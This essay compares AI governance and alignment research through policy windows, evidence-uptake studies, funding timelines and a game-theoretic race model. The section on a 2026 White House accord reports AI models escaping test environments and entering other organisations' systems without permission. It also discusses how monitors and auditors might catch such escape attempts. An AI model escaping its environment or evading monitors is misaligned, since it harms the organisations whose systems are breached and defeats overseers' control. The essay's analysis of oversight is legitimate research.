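The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gives the fullest explanation of why decision-makers need help. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), director Ben Garfinkel writes that people in government, industry and civil society lack basic information about what AI can do and how it is affecting the world. They often don't know all their policy options, and their institutions are short of expert staff. GovAI responds by doing research and training people who might go on to work in those institutions.

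Some AI governance research is meant for a very specific user. One project suggested how the US Department of Labor could better measure AI's effects on jobs, as the government's AI Action Plan requires. Another compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The totals were similar, so cheap construction and operation probably do not explain why American companies want to build in the Emirates. The estimate leaves out differences in how long a large data centre must wait for a grid connection. An official who wants to keep data centres in the United States might therefore look at grid connection delays before offering a subsidy.

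Other GovAI work turns technical results into terms officials can use. AI companies test whether their models could help someone misuse biology, but a health minister can't tell from a test score how worried to be. Luca Righetti built a simple risk model to connect AI capabilities to expected harm. He supposed that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti put the expected harm at 12,000 additional deaths a year, or about $100 billion. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and a value of roughly $8 million per death. The uncertainty is large, as Righetti's reviewers agreed, but a government can compare $100 billion with the price of a safeguard.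 The figure would be much less useful to someone trying to make an AI model refuse dangerous requests.

The claim about audiences is right about who should use the answers but not about who should do the work, because governance organisations also recruit researchers. They do so as eagerly as the UK AI Security Institute, which provides reading lists for newcomers. MIRI used its announcement to look for a new team leader, Anthropic offers fellowships, and 74 people took part in GovAI's full-time fellowship in 2025.

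### A technical agenda arranged for officials

In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. Casper and Mindermann (2026), with a third lead writer, Oskar Galeev, set out the result in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They limit the main report to technical research, excluding research on AI policy, and describe it as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

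The main report has four parts. *Risk assessment* covers measuring what a system can do and how much harm it might cause. *Development* covers specifying, building and verifying a system, and *control* covers monitoring it and intervening once it exists. *Societal resilience* covers preparing for failures and misuse that nobody prevented, and it became a separate part this year because incidents had increased. This order would seem natural to an engineer because it mostly follows the stages of making and running a system.

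Before the main report comes a four-page note that sorts the same research by policy area. There are seven areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify), and loss of control. Each begins with what is at stake, then lists priorities in fairly plain language, with references back to the technical sections. For child safety, the research comes from three of the four parts:

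| Priority for child safety | Where the research appears in the main report |
|---|---|
| Shared filters to remove abuse material from training data | Development: building the system |
| Ways to remove a model's ability to create fake nude images, with safeguards that survive later modification | Development: building the system |
| Detection tools, watermarks and standards for labelling content | Societal resilience: monitoring the AI ecosystem |
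| Measurements of how often these harms occur and how they affect children | Risk assessment: downstream impacts |

The modification problem arises because someone who has downloaded a model can continue training it. If a developer trained the model to refuse requests for fake nude images, further training can undo that. Filtering abusive material out of the original training data leaves less for a later user to bring back. Casper and Mindermann consider careful filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

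Making safeguards survive modification is a single research problem for an engineer. The note for officials lists it under four of the seven areas, because a modified model might help with hacking or biological weapons as well as with abuse images. A government may have a separate department for each of these, and each department can see from the note which part of the same technical work concerns it.

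Its contributors also think the science on child safety is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacles are limited standardisation and adoption, and safeguards that are too easy to remove. Officials could easily miss this judgement in a list of research problems. A government with money for only one project might do more good by getting companies to use an existing detector than by paying for a better one. Casper and Mindermann similarly argue that existing methods could have prevented many AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them, which suggests that technical researchers also have readers who may not act.

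This is the best counterexample to a strict division of audiences, because the research stays the same while its intended reader changes. Officials helped to prepare it, including staff from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the EU AI Office and the Korean and Japanese safety institutes. But the note is for officials who fund research, develop standards or coordinate with other countries. The contributors deliberately left out governance questions that a legislator might face, such as whether to ban apps that create fake nude images, or who should be liable when someone modifies a model to produce them. The Singapore Consensus therefore weakens the claim about audience more than it weakens Dafoe's distinction between building AI and designing the institutions around it.

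### Whether those readers act

Officials may never read research written for them. One rough measure of whether it reaches them is how often policy documents cite it. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat et al., 2026) covers 17.5 million documents from Overton, a database of policy publications. Only 7.7% of them, about 1.35 million, contained scholarly references. Overton's coverage is uneven, so the exact share matters less than how low it is.

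Policy documents disproportionately cite articles that other academics cite heavily, according to studies discussed in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025). The research cited in AI policy documents comes predominantly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. MIRI, the Partnership on AI, Anthropic and GovAI published the documents described above themselves. Either such work has less influence than its authors hope, or much of its influence comes through channels that leave no citation, such as private briefings. The figures don't separate alignment research from governance research, so they can't show which reaches officials more often.

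*Troubling translation* (Meyer, Oduro, Marwick and Johnson, 2025, *Internet Policy Review*) argues that the advice researchers often hear, to "translate" their findings for policymakers, is too simple. The article is about sociotechnical research on AI and draws on two case studies.

One case is a consortium, announced with more than 200 members, that the US government set up to support the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The other, Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*, is much more like a study group, in which scholars and government leaders learn from one another about the social effects of data and technology. From these cases, Meyer and colleagues conclude that, besides communicating simply, researchers have to build relationships with officials and practitioners and cope with the uneven conditions under which the three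 groups meet. The article recommends existing government mechanisms that many academics may not know about. For example, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows a US university to lend a researcher to a federal agency.

Two cases can make this conclusion plausible, but they cannot measure how much relationships matter, and neither shows what the same officials would have done without the meetings. Three of the four authors work at Data & Society, the research institute that runs the second programme, so they know it well but also have a reason to judge it favourably. Relationships with a government office can also be fragile. In June 2025, little more than a year after the consortium began, the US government renamed the AI Safety Institute and gave it a new mission.

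GovAI's experience still fits the argument about relationships. It reports a growing number of requests for expert advice from companies and governments, and people from its training programmes have gone on to the US Senate, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers who take government jobs can use what they know without citing it. Lisa Soder, who wrote with Reuel and colleagues in 2024 about governments' shortage of technical experts, is listed among the Singapore contributors as a member of the EU AI Office.

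Evidence of cause and effect comes from outside AI. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, run in partnership with a national association of municipalities.

The first experiment tested whether officials wanted research and believed it. The researchers asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They then offered each official the result of a trial from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. Officials could buy it with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and gave up about $36 worth on average. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates roughly a third of the way towards it on average, though about a quarter did not change theirs.

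The officials gave larger studies more weight, but less than the statistics would justify. The Colombian trial was almost 11 times the size of one of the Jamaican trials. Under some simplifying assumptions, an ideal reasoner would give it almost 11 times as much weight relative to their prior beliefs. The officials gave it only 1.8 times as much.

The second experiment tracked actual policy. In late 2016, 1,818 mayors attended a convention in Brasília shortly before starting their terms. Hjort and colleagues chose 881 at random and invited them to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters. An instructor explained the letters and presented trials of their effects. In Peru, for example, a reminder had raised tax compliance by 10%. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 31.7% of respondents reported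 using reminders. Attending the session raised the figure by 10.3 percentage points.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and they tended to be younger and better educated, so comparing them with everybody else would have been misleading. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the invited mayors with all the others, then scaled up the difference to allow for those who stayed away, which gave the 10.3-point estimate. This implies that the invitation itself raised adoption by only about 4 points. The standard error on the 10.3 points is 5.3, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21. The research session probably changed policy, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

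Other results support this reading. Tax officials in the invited municipalities also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that mayors passed the information on. The session had no effect on unrelated policies such as electronic procurement. However, Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without supporting evidence would have worked just as well.

How far this applies to AI depends on the decision. A reminder letter is cheap, and a mayor can introduce it without asking anybody outside the town hall. Several trials had measured its effect, and the mayors heard about them from an organisation they trusted, early enough to use the information. A few decisions in AI governance are similar. For instance, GovAI researchers proposed a standard way for companies to report tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities, and a company could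 adopt it alone at little cost. The Department of Labor could improve its surveys without a new treaty.

A worldwide halt to AI development is at the other extreme. Nobody can run a trial of it, several governments would have to agree, and companies with a lot of money at stake would oppose it. Tracking exported chips falls between these cases. Congress can require it, but legislators, unlike the mayors in Brasília, have to choose between experts who disagree about whether it is feasible.

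Party loyalty may create a further difference. The Brazilian officials showed no tendency to favour results that confirmed what they already believed, but they were judging a programme for small children. American AI policy looked bipartisan at first, but later events have raised doubts that this will last. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff studied the question by surveying 129 state legislators and examining debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. If support for a rule becomes a sign of party membership, evidence about its effects will probably change fewer votes.

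*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), a post on a London School of Economics blog, describes one experiment that tested how legislators respond to information about AI. Working with a think tank, the researchers emailed about 7,300 American state legislators to invite them to a webinar in December 2021. They randomly varied which of six versions they sent. Each version told a story, gave expert information or just described the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either ethics or technological competition. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended the webinar. Stories worked about as well as expert information.

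Clicking on a link is very different from changing a law, so the result is weak evidence of whether the legislators would have acted. But it raises the same doubt as the Brazilian study, that readers may respond to research because someone describes a problem memorably, with little regard for the quality of the evidence. That would be a serious difficulty for governance agendas, whose main promise is that better answers will lead to better decisions.

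### Evidence that would settle it

The claim about named readers would be fairly easy to test. Two people could independently record, for a large sample of agendas, who should do the research, who should use it and what decision it should inform. A third person, seeing only the intended users, would then guess whether each agenda was about alignment or governance. If the guesses were nearly always right, the Singapore Consensus would be an exception. If they were often wrong, audience would be a poor way to tell the two fields apart.

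Finding out whether answers reach their intended users would take longer. Researchers could select questions from both kinds of agenda, find the published answers, and ask the intended users whether they had seen those answers and what they did as a result. For alignment, this would mean asking AI companies which safety methods they had adopted. If companies ignore useful methods as often as officials ignore useful reports, the two fields have much the same problem getting their work used.

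A randomised experiment would be more convincing, but it would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 32% to 36%, it would need about 2,200 participants in each group, more than twice as many as in Brazil. There are only about 200 national governments, which is too few. There are enough American state legislators, and researchers could send half of them the answer to a narrow question about AI and later count who sponsored a relevant bill. But legislators in the same chamber talk to one another, so the information would spread to the other half, and assigning whole states to each group would leave only 50 units to compare. For a decision made by a single government, such as whether to require location checks on exported chips, researchers would have to compare drafts from before and after an answer appeared and ask the drafters what they had read.

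## How deadlines and policy windows shape the work

Governance research often depends on timing, because an election, a scandal or a legal deadline can force officials to decide whether or not researchers have finished. The Brazilian mayors, for example, learned about tax reminder letters in a session shortly before they took office, when they could still plan around them. The same session two years into their terms might have achieved much less. Alignment researchers have deadlines too, but theirs depend mainly on how quickly AI systems improve.

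### Kingdon's policy windows

A policy window is a short period in which a policy change that opponents or indifference normally block becomes possible. The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea in a 1984 book about the American federal government. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that Kingdon thought officials' noticing a problem, seeking possible solutions, and choosing one were separate "streams" of activity that can happen in any order.

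The *problem stream* concerns which problems get officials' attention, since they take only a few seriously at a time. An accident can draw attention to a problem, especially if it confirms an existing worry. How people describe a problem also matters. Over five decades, they have described tobacco as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful but legal product, and as part of an epidemic, and each description suggests a different policy.

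The *policy stream* contains the proposals, which academics, congressional staff, officials and interest groups circulate, criticise and revise, often for years. Kingdon called this "softening". The proposals that survive usually look technically workable, fit the values of the specialists who discuss them, and have tolerable costs. They also need a reasonable chance of winning over the public and elected politicians.

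The *political stream* determines whether people in power have a motive and an opportunity to act. A new government, a change in the balance of Congress, or a change in the national mood may give them both.

A policy window opens when a problem has officials' attention, a workable proposal exists, and the people in power are willing to adopt it. Someone still has to persuade them that the proposal addresses the problem, and most windows close before anyone uses them. Kingdon called the people who do this persuading policy entrepreneurs. They may be politicians or interest group leaders, and they put a lot of time and effort into promoting a favoured solution.

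The proposal has to exist beforehand because a scandal may dominate the news for only a week, whereas a plan for major change may need years of revision. If officials start looking for options only after the scandal, another will probably have replaced it before they finish. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may keep paying attention to a problem only if they know a solution exists. When the attacks of 11 September 2001 made sweeping changes to American aviation security possible, the political scientist Thomas Birkland found, earlier events had already put many of the ideas into discussion.

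Having a proposal ready can also lead to bad policy. Someone who has favoured licensing AI developers for ten years may see licensing as the answer to every incident, including those it would not have prevented.

Kingdon's theory is popular, but researchers often apply it loosely. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis identified 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it. They repeat an earlier complaint that researchers use the same terms but define them differently. Cairney (2017) considers most applications superficial. If people only recognise a window after a law has passed, no failed proposal can count against the theory. The theory still helps explain why timing matters, but it is poor at predicting which proposals will succeed.

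### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to which the other three report.

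Kingdon's streams fit the case fairly well. The problem was fresh, because Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. The proposal was familiar, since large companies have long used internal controls, auditors and board committees to check their accounts. The politics favoured a voluntary agreement. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, speaking at the unveiling, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules and said that AI firms should police themselves. A proposal for a licensing law could have cited the same incidents but would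 probably have failed.

The accord contained no dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

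A researcher who began on the day of the accord had 93 days before the first deadline and 124 before the second. One who waited until the dates were known had 28 and 59 days. The table gives rough estimates of what someone could do in the longer period.

| Question | Work it needs | Ready by 31 January if begun on 29 September? |
|---|---|---|
| Which controls would have stopped the testing incidents? | Comparing the companies' accounts of the incidents with their safety policies | Yes, for the incidents they have described |
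| How can an auditor stay independent of the company that pays it? | Adapting rules on fees and conflicts of interest from financial auditing | Probably, as a first draft |
| Which incidents should companies report to the government, and how soon? | Comparing reporting rules in aviation and cybersecurity | Probably |
| Does a monitor reliably catch a model that leaves its test environment? | Staged attempts, and evidence that they resemble real ones | In part |
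| How can an auditor tell whether a model is aligned? | Methods that work on different models and that other auditors can reproduce | Only if earlier work had nearly finished the job |

Researchers need to start on some questions, such as the one about monitors, long before the answers are needed. Suppose an auditor stages 300 attempts by a model to leave its test environment, and the monitor catches all of them. If the monitor missed 1% of attempts, it would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can be fairly confident that it misses less than 1%. A team with access to the model and enough computing power might run these tests in a few days.

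But the calculation holds only if the staged attempts are typical of what the model would do on its own. If they aren't, 300 successes may mean very little. Researchers are still working out how well staged tests predict real behaviour. The Paris Peace Forum white paper *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) describes the shared tests of models' cyber abilities as mostly stylised exercises, with no agreed standard for adequate evidence. Independent researchers also depend on developers for access to the best models, and developers can withdraw it. The auditors hired this December will have to use whatever progress researchers have made on these problems since Reuel and Bucknall listed them in 2024.

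Research that misses January may still be useful. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. In October the task force adopted its charter, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends around 12 February. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects, one of which is "model control and accountability". Someone who finishes a paper on auditors' independence in mid-January could still send it to the advisers, although by then the companies should have signed their first contracts.

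These dates don't matter to a complexity theorist working on UK AISI's question about debate between AI systems. A proof or counterexample would be just as correct if it came a few months later. Companies can hire auditors without the answer, and no official is waiting for it.

### The deadline for alignment research

A theorist's proof can still come too late. If companies start relying on AI systems for questions that people cannot judge unaided before anyone has a dependable way to check the answers, a later proof may not prevent the harm, even if it is correct. The deadline depends on when AI systems can take on such questions, which forecasters can only estimate.

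A sensible research plan can quickly go out of date as models improve. UK AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models can complete without help. In late 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by early 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Paris Peace Forum. Over a year, tasks become 2.8 times as long at the earlier rate and 5.9 times as long at the later one. At the later rate, a team that designed a year-long study around one-hour tasks would publish it when models could handle tasks of nearly six hours. These figures cover only cyber tasks, so they don't show when anyone will need debate.

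A policy window may open again, since a bill that fails this year can return in next year's defence act, but a capability rarely disappears once several developers have it. However, companies and governments can postpone a dangerous capability by slowing development, while a researcher can do little to postpone an election. Successful governance can therefore give alignment researchers more time.

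Some alignment research has a political deadline as well. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies' new controls are supposed to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". Six companies therefore need a way to monitor alignment, even a crude one, by the end of January. Researchers who have already tested a method on several models have a good chance of seeing it adopted, and the companies may have built their procedures around it by the time someone produces a better one in June.

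Many questions in governance agendas have no date attached. No legislature is about to vote on Dafoe's questions about ideal governance, and no decision is scheduled on MIRI's proposed worldwide halt. Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026*, by contrast, begins with the year's calendar: a summit in India, an EU code on labelling AI content, the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a G7 summit. Its priorities include common templates for documenting AI systems and ways for governments to recognise one another's audits, both of which would have been useful to the six companies in December.

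Kingdon's account supports working now on some questions that have no deadline, because policymakers will need years to get used to a proposal for new institutions. But the policy window for such a proposal may never open. Someone planning a worldwide halt to AI development is betting that governments will eventually want one and won't have time then to design it from scratch.

Timing generally matters more in governance research than in technical alignment research, but both fields include work that is urgent and work that is not. Researchers can take the time they need to get a theorem about debate or a theory of ideal institutions right. A method for monitoring models or a rule for choosing auditors loses much of its value if it arrives after companies have settled on something else. Work is urgent when it informs a known decision that a known person has to make, which is probably more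 common in governance.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Policy windows can also close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists this among the consequences of poor agenda management. Officials facing such a deadline have to act on weak evidence or miss the window.

In "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy", published in *Science* in July 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Governments could do this before they know how dangerous the models are, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outsiders who test AI products in good faith.

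Members of the same group had published an earlier version of this proposal in 2024, and calls for evidence-based AI policy had already drawn criticism. In "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agreed that policymakers need evidence but objected to setting the standard so high that governments neglect risks that are hard to study. They pointed out that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation, as in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They therefore argued that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks, and proposed 15 goals to that end.

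The two groups agree about a lot, since both want rules that produce evidence, and they differ more in emphasis. The hard question is what to do about a serious risk while it is still poorly understood. For example, a rule could bar a company from connecting an AI agent to the internet during a test without a second person's approval. Nobody knows how many incidents this would prevent, but agents have already entered other organisations' systems, the rule is a small burden, and a regulator could withdraw it next month, so waiting for a careful estimate would be a mistake. A ban on training larger models is much harder to judge, and a general principle about evidence does not settle it. The ban could sacrifice large benefits if the danger is small, but delaying it could be disastrous if the danger is great.

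Casper and his colleagues have the stronger argument on one point. A high standard of proof can reward secrecy, because a company that keeps its test results private can truthfully tell a legislator that there is little public evidence.

A third approach tries to make policy less dependent on estimates of risk. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an article published in their own names on the OECD's AI policy site, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) distinguish risk from uncertainty. Officials face a risk when they can estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and uncertainty when they cannot reliably estimate one or both. They may know that AI systems can help with certain cyber tasks without knowing how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across an economy. Régis and colleagues present a guide to reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread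 of harm, and keeping the ability to adapt, produced with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila.

A hospital might build resilience by keeping offline backups of patient records, which help whether an attack comes from an AI agent or a person. A health ministry can pay for these backups before anyone has estimated the odds of an attack. Resilience reduces the need for estimates, but a ministry that has money for either backups or a stockpile of protective equipment needs at least a rough idea of whether a cyberattack or an epidemic is more likely.

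The accord is an example of acting early, because companies have to hire auditors before anyone has agreed what an audit of a frontier model should include. Casper and his colleagues might defend this as a way to produce evidence. That defence would be stronger if other people could see the auditors' findings, but none of the five dated commitments covers publishing them.

### Paying for work before anyone needs it

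If proposals have to exist before a policy window opens, someone has to fund them while few people are interested. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, studied this problem by consulting researchers and funders in ten countries. They concluded that established ways of funding research do not suit a field that needs both long-term capacity and answers within months. In their view, how funders allocate money is a bigger constraint than the amount.

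Most funders invite proposals once a year and assess them in several stages. An American philanthropic funder told the consultation that payment comes about five months after the call for proposals at best, with delays at the board and in the payment process. Researchers described threat scenarios that became obsolete while they were preparing their projects. If a funder had issued a call on the day of the White House accord, the first money would have arrived around the end of February, after both of the companies' deadlines. UK AISI announced the Alignment Project's first grants about seven months after launching it. A wait of that length matters little to a complexity theorist, but it would have ruled out any contribution to the companies' minimum standards.

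The consultation covered research on AI and cybersecurity, where attackers adapt from week to week, so its findings may not apply to slower subjects such as the design of international institutions. The evidence is also largely anonymous testimony from people who would benefit from a better funding system, and the forum is recruiting funders for its own initiative. Still, the basic arithmetic does not depend on their opinions.

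Quicker grants would help only with the second need. If a method takes three years to validate, a researcher can't finish it in a month, even if the grant arrives within a week. Kingdon's theory suggests paying for standing teams, whose members develop proposals in quiet periods and can set other work aside when a window opens. Funders would have to commit money before knowing which questions the teams will work on, and they would have to stay in business. A fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months, and the recipients lost their support when FTX collapsed in 2022.

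### Testing whether preparation matters

Advocates of preparing research in advance can point to successes, but people tend to prepare proposals they already expect to pass. A fair test has to separate the effect of preparation from the popularity of the idea.

The accord offers a small test of whether published proposals influence company standards. Before the end of January, someone could collect the published proposals for minimum controls on AI models and the six companies' existing safety policies. If the companies release their new standards, a reader could look for specific details, such as a required number of staged escape attempts, that appear in an earlier proposal but in none of the old policies. A match would suggest that the proposal influenced the standards, particularly if the people who drafted them confirmed it. If the standards only restate what the companies were already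 doing, the proposals probably had little effect.

A stronger test would choose which topics to fund at random. Paris Peace Forum mentions a European foundation that draws lots among applications that have passed a quality threshold. Similarly, a funder could identify 60 policy topics that deserve a detailed proposal, pay for proposals on 30 chosen at random, and wait five years. Suppose policy windows open for ten topics in each group, and new policies pass on six of the funded topics and three of the unfunded ones. If preparation made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 30%, the funder would need about 84 windows. If a third of topics get a window, that means about 250 topics, probably more than any funder of AI governance could find good proposals for.

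American state legislatures could provide more cases, because they often consider similar bills at different times. Researchers could compare states where a detailed proposal was available with states where it was not. They would have to define an open policy window before looking at which bills passed. They would also need to explain why some states had the proposal first.

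## What social-science methods contribute

Governance researchers use several methods from the social sciences. They compare American states, study historical cases, model competition mathematically, survey the public and officials, run exercises, measure the economy and review past policies. Alignment researchers rely mostly on proofs and on experiments with AI systems.

### History, surveys and exercises

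People who want international control of AI often study the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban and destroy the bombs first. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council against Soviet opposition. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

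Zaidi and Dafoe drew lessons from this episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), but several explanations fit it. The plan may have failed because it let the United States keep its bombs during the transition, in which case a better sequence of steps might have saved it. The loss of the veto may have been the obstacle. Or Stalin may have already decided to have a bomb and would have rejected any plan. Someone designing the worldwide halt to AI development that MIRI favours would take a different lesson from each, and one failure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Adding cases such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helps a little, but there are few of them, and they differ in many ways. AI also differs from uranium because anyone who has a model's files can copy them, though not the chips needed to run them.

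Surveys can reach large numbers of people. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 82% agreed that people should manage AI or robots carefully. The sampling error is only about two percentage points, but almost any policy counts as careful management to somebody. Wording can matter far more than sampling. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 54% of Americans thought their government should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75% thought it should not allow them. So if a survey finds that most voters would "not allow" some AI system, a legislator should ask how many would forbid it.

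Surveys of officials also tend to get few responses. Schiff's survey of 129 state legislators covered under 2% of the roughly 7,400 in office. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of almost nine points, and legislators who answer questions about AI are probably more interested in it than the rest.

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments or companies in an invented crisis. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns from 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, including the destabilising effect of races between developers. The sessions can't show how likely a real race is, because the designers wrote the rules, facilitators decided the consequences of each move, and no player stood to lose an election or a company.

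Exercises are better at finding gaps in a plan. Anthropic wants to design a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, which might reveal that a board has no way to meet within a day, or that two officials each expect the other to order a shutdown. One session is enough to find such a fault, and the organisation can fix it without knowing how likely the crisis is.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *x*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *x* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with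 probability 1 − *s*.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much capability matters to winning compared with skipping precautions. When *µ* is 10, the most capable team can be so far ahead that a rival gains little by dropping every precaution. When *µ* is near zero, the winner depends almost entirely on which team takes the fewest precautions.

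For three cases, Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same safety level *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case lowering its safety adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, which reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

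If each team knows only its own capability, similar reasoning gives *s* = *x*/*k*, where *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. Weak teams take the most risk, because they would rarely win otherwise.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap *Δ* between the two best teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must set its own safety below *s* − *Δ*, so overtaking is worth at most about *s* − *Δ*. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, and the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*. In all three cases, *s* is capped at 1 if the formula gives more.

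Averaging over the possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster:

| What teams know | Chance of disaster when *µ* is low | Chance of disaster when *µ* is high |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − *µ*/(*en*), if *µ* < *en* | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*k*), if *µ* < *k* | *k^n*/((*n* + 1)*µ^n*) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if *µ* < *e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ^n*) |

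In a race between two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, *µ* equals *en*, so with no information both teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. With private information, *k* is 2 and the risk is 4/(3 × 4), or one third. With public information, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or five twelfths. The next table adds a race with five teams and a race in which capability matters more, both also with *e* = 1.

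| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 2, two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *µ* = 2, five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| *µ* = 10, two teams | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| *µ* = 10, five teams | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Public information is usually the most dangerous, but with two teams and both *e* and *µ* at 0.5, private information is riskier (78% versus 67%).

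Adding teams also generally makes the race more dangerous, except in the private case with a high *µ*, where the risk falls from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

The result about information complicates the case for having AI companies publish what their systems can do, because a company that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to skip tests. But the model includes no regulator, and governments need some of the same information to enforce an agreement to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach. This concern therefore applies more strongly to announcements that rivals can read than to confidential reports to a government.

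Armstrong and colleagues listed several of their model's simplifications. Real teams have imprecise information about one another, feel more enmity towards some rivals than others, and adjust over time instead of moving straight to an equilibrium. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers pointed out that the model has no regulator and that a developer may need to make a system safe in some respects for it to work at all. A self-driving car that keeps crashing, for example, will not win customers. If safety adds to performance, the basic trade-off in *x* − *s* is weaker than in the model.

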